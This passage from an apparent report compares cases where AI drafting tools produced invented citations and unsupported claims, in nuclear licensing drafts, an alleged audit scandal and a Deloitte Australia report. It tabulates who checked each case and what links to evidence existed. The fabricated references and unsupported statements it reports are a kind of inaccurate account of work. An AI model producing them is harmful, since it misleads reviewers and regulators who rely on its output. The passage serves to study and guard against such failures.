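Looking up each cited source would have caught the invented works before publication. Rudge noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and took this as a sign that the original claim was not based on any particular source. Links from each claim to its evidence, recorded at the time of writing, would have let the department check this.

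The invented references were also a reason to search more widely, because the tool that produced them may have produced other unsupported statements nearby, including some with no citation. Replacing the references would not correct those statements.

### What the cases share and lack

| Case | What the links connected | Who checked | Search for shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordian | Draft text to source documents and regulations | An expert reviewer | No published search; a discrepancy tool is planned |
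| Reactor center | Draft text to document identifiers | The project team and safety analysts | The team suggested causes but did not test them |
| Delve, as alleged | Audit conclusions to evidence that the accusers call invented | Auditors whose independence the accusers dispute | Former customers compared the reports |
| Deloitte Australia | Claims to publications and a court judgment, some of them invented | An outside researcher, after publication | Deloitte checked the references again |

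All four cases involved citations or supporting documents and people responsible for checking the work, but in the Delve and Deloitte cases, outsiders raised the alarm. At the reactor center, the causes became clearer once the team read the analysts' comments together. Gordian's confusion of limits and ranges is also a general pattern, but the published accounts leave out the individual errors behind it.

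The nuclear accounts lack the figures a reader would need to judge the tools: the number of statements checked, the share that were wrong and the share of errors that reviewers caught. They also don't include complete process records for the drafts. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a blog post about Gordian, argues that the nuclear industry invented strict methods of accounting for its materials but has no equivalent for the AI that now writes its applications.

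None of the published accounts describes a full extent-of-condition review. The Department of Energy could try one on Gordian's draft by checking every operating range in the 208 pages against its source table.
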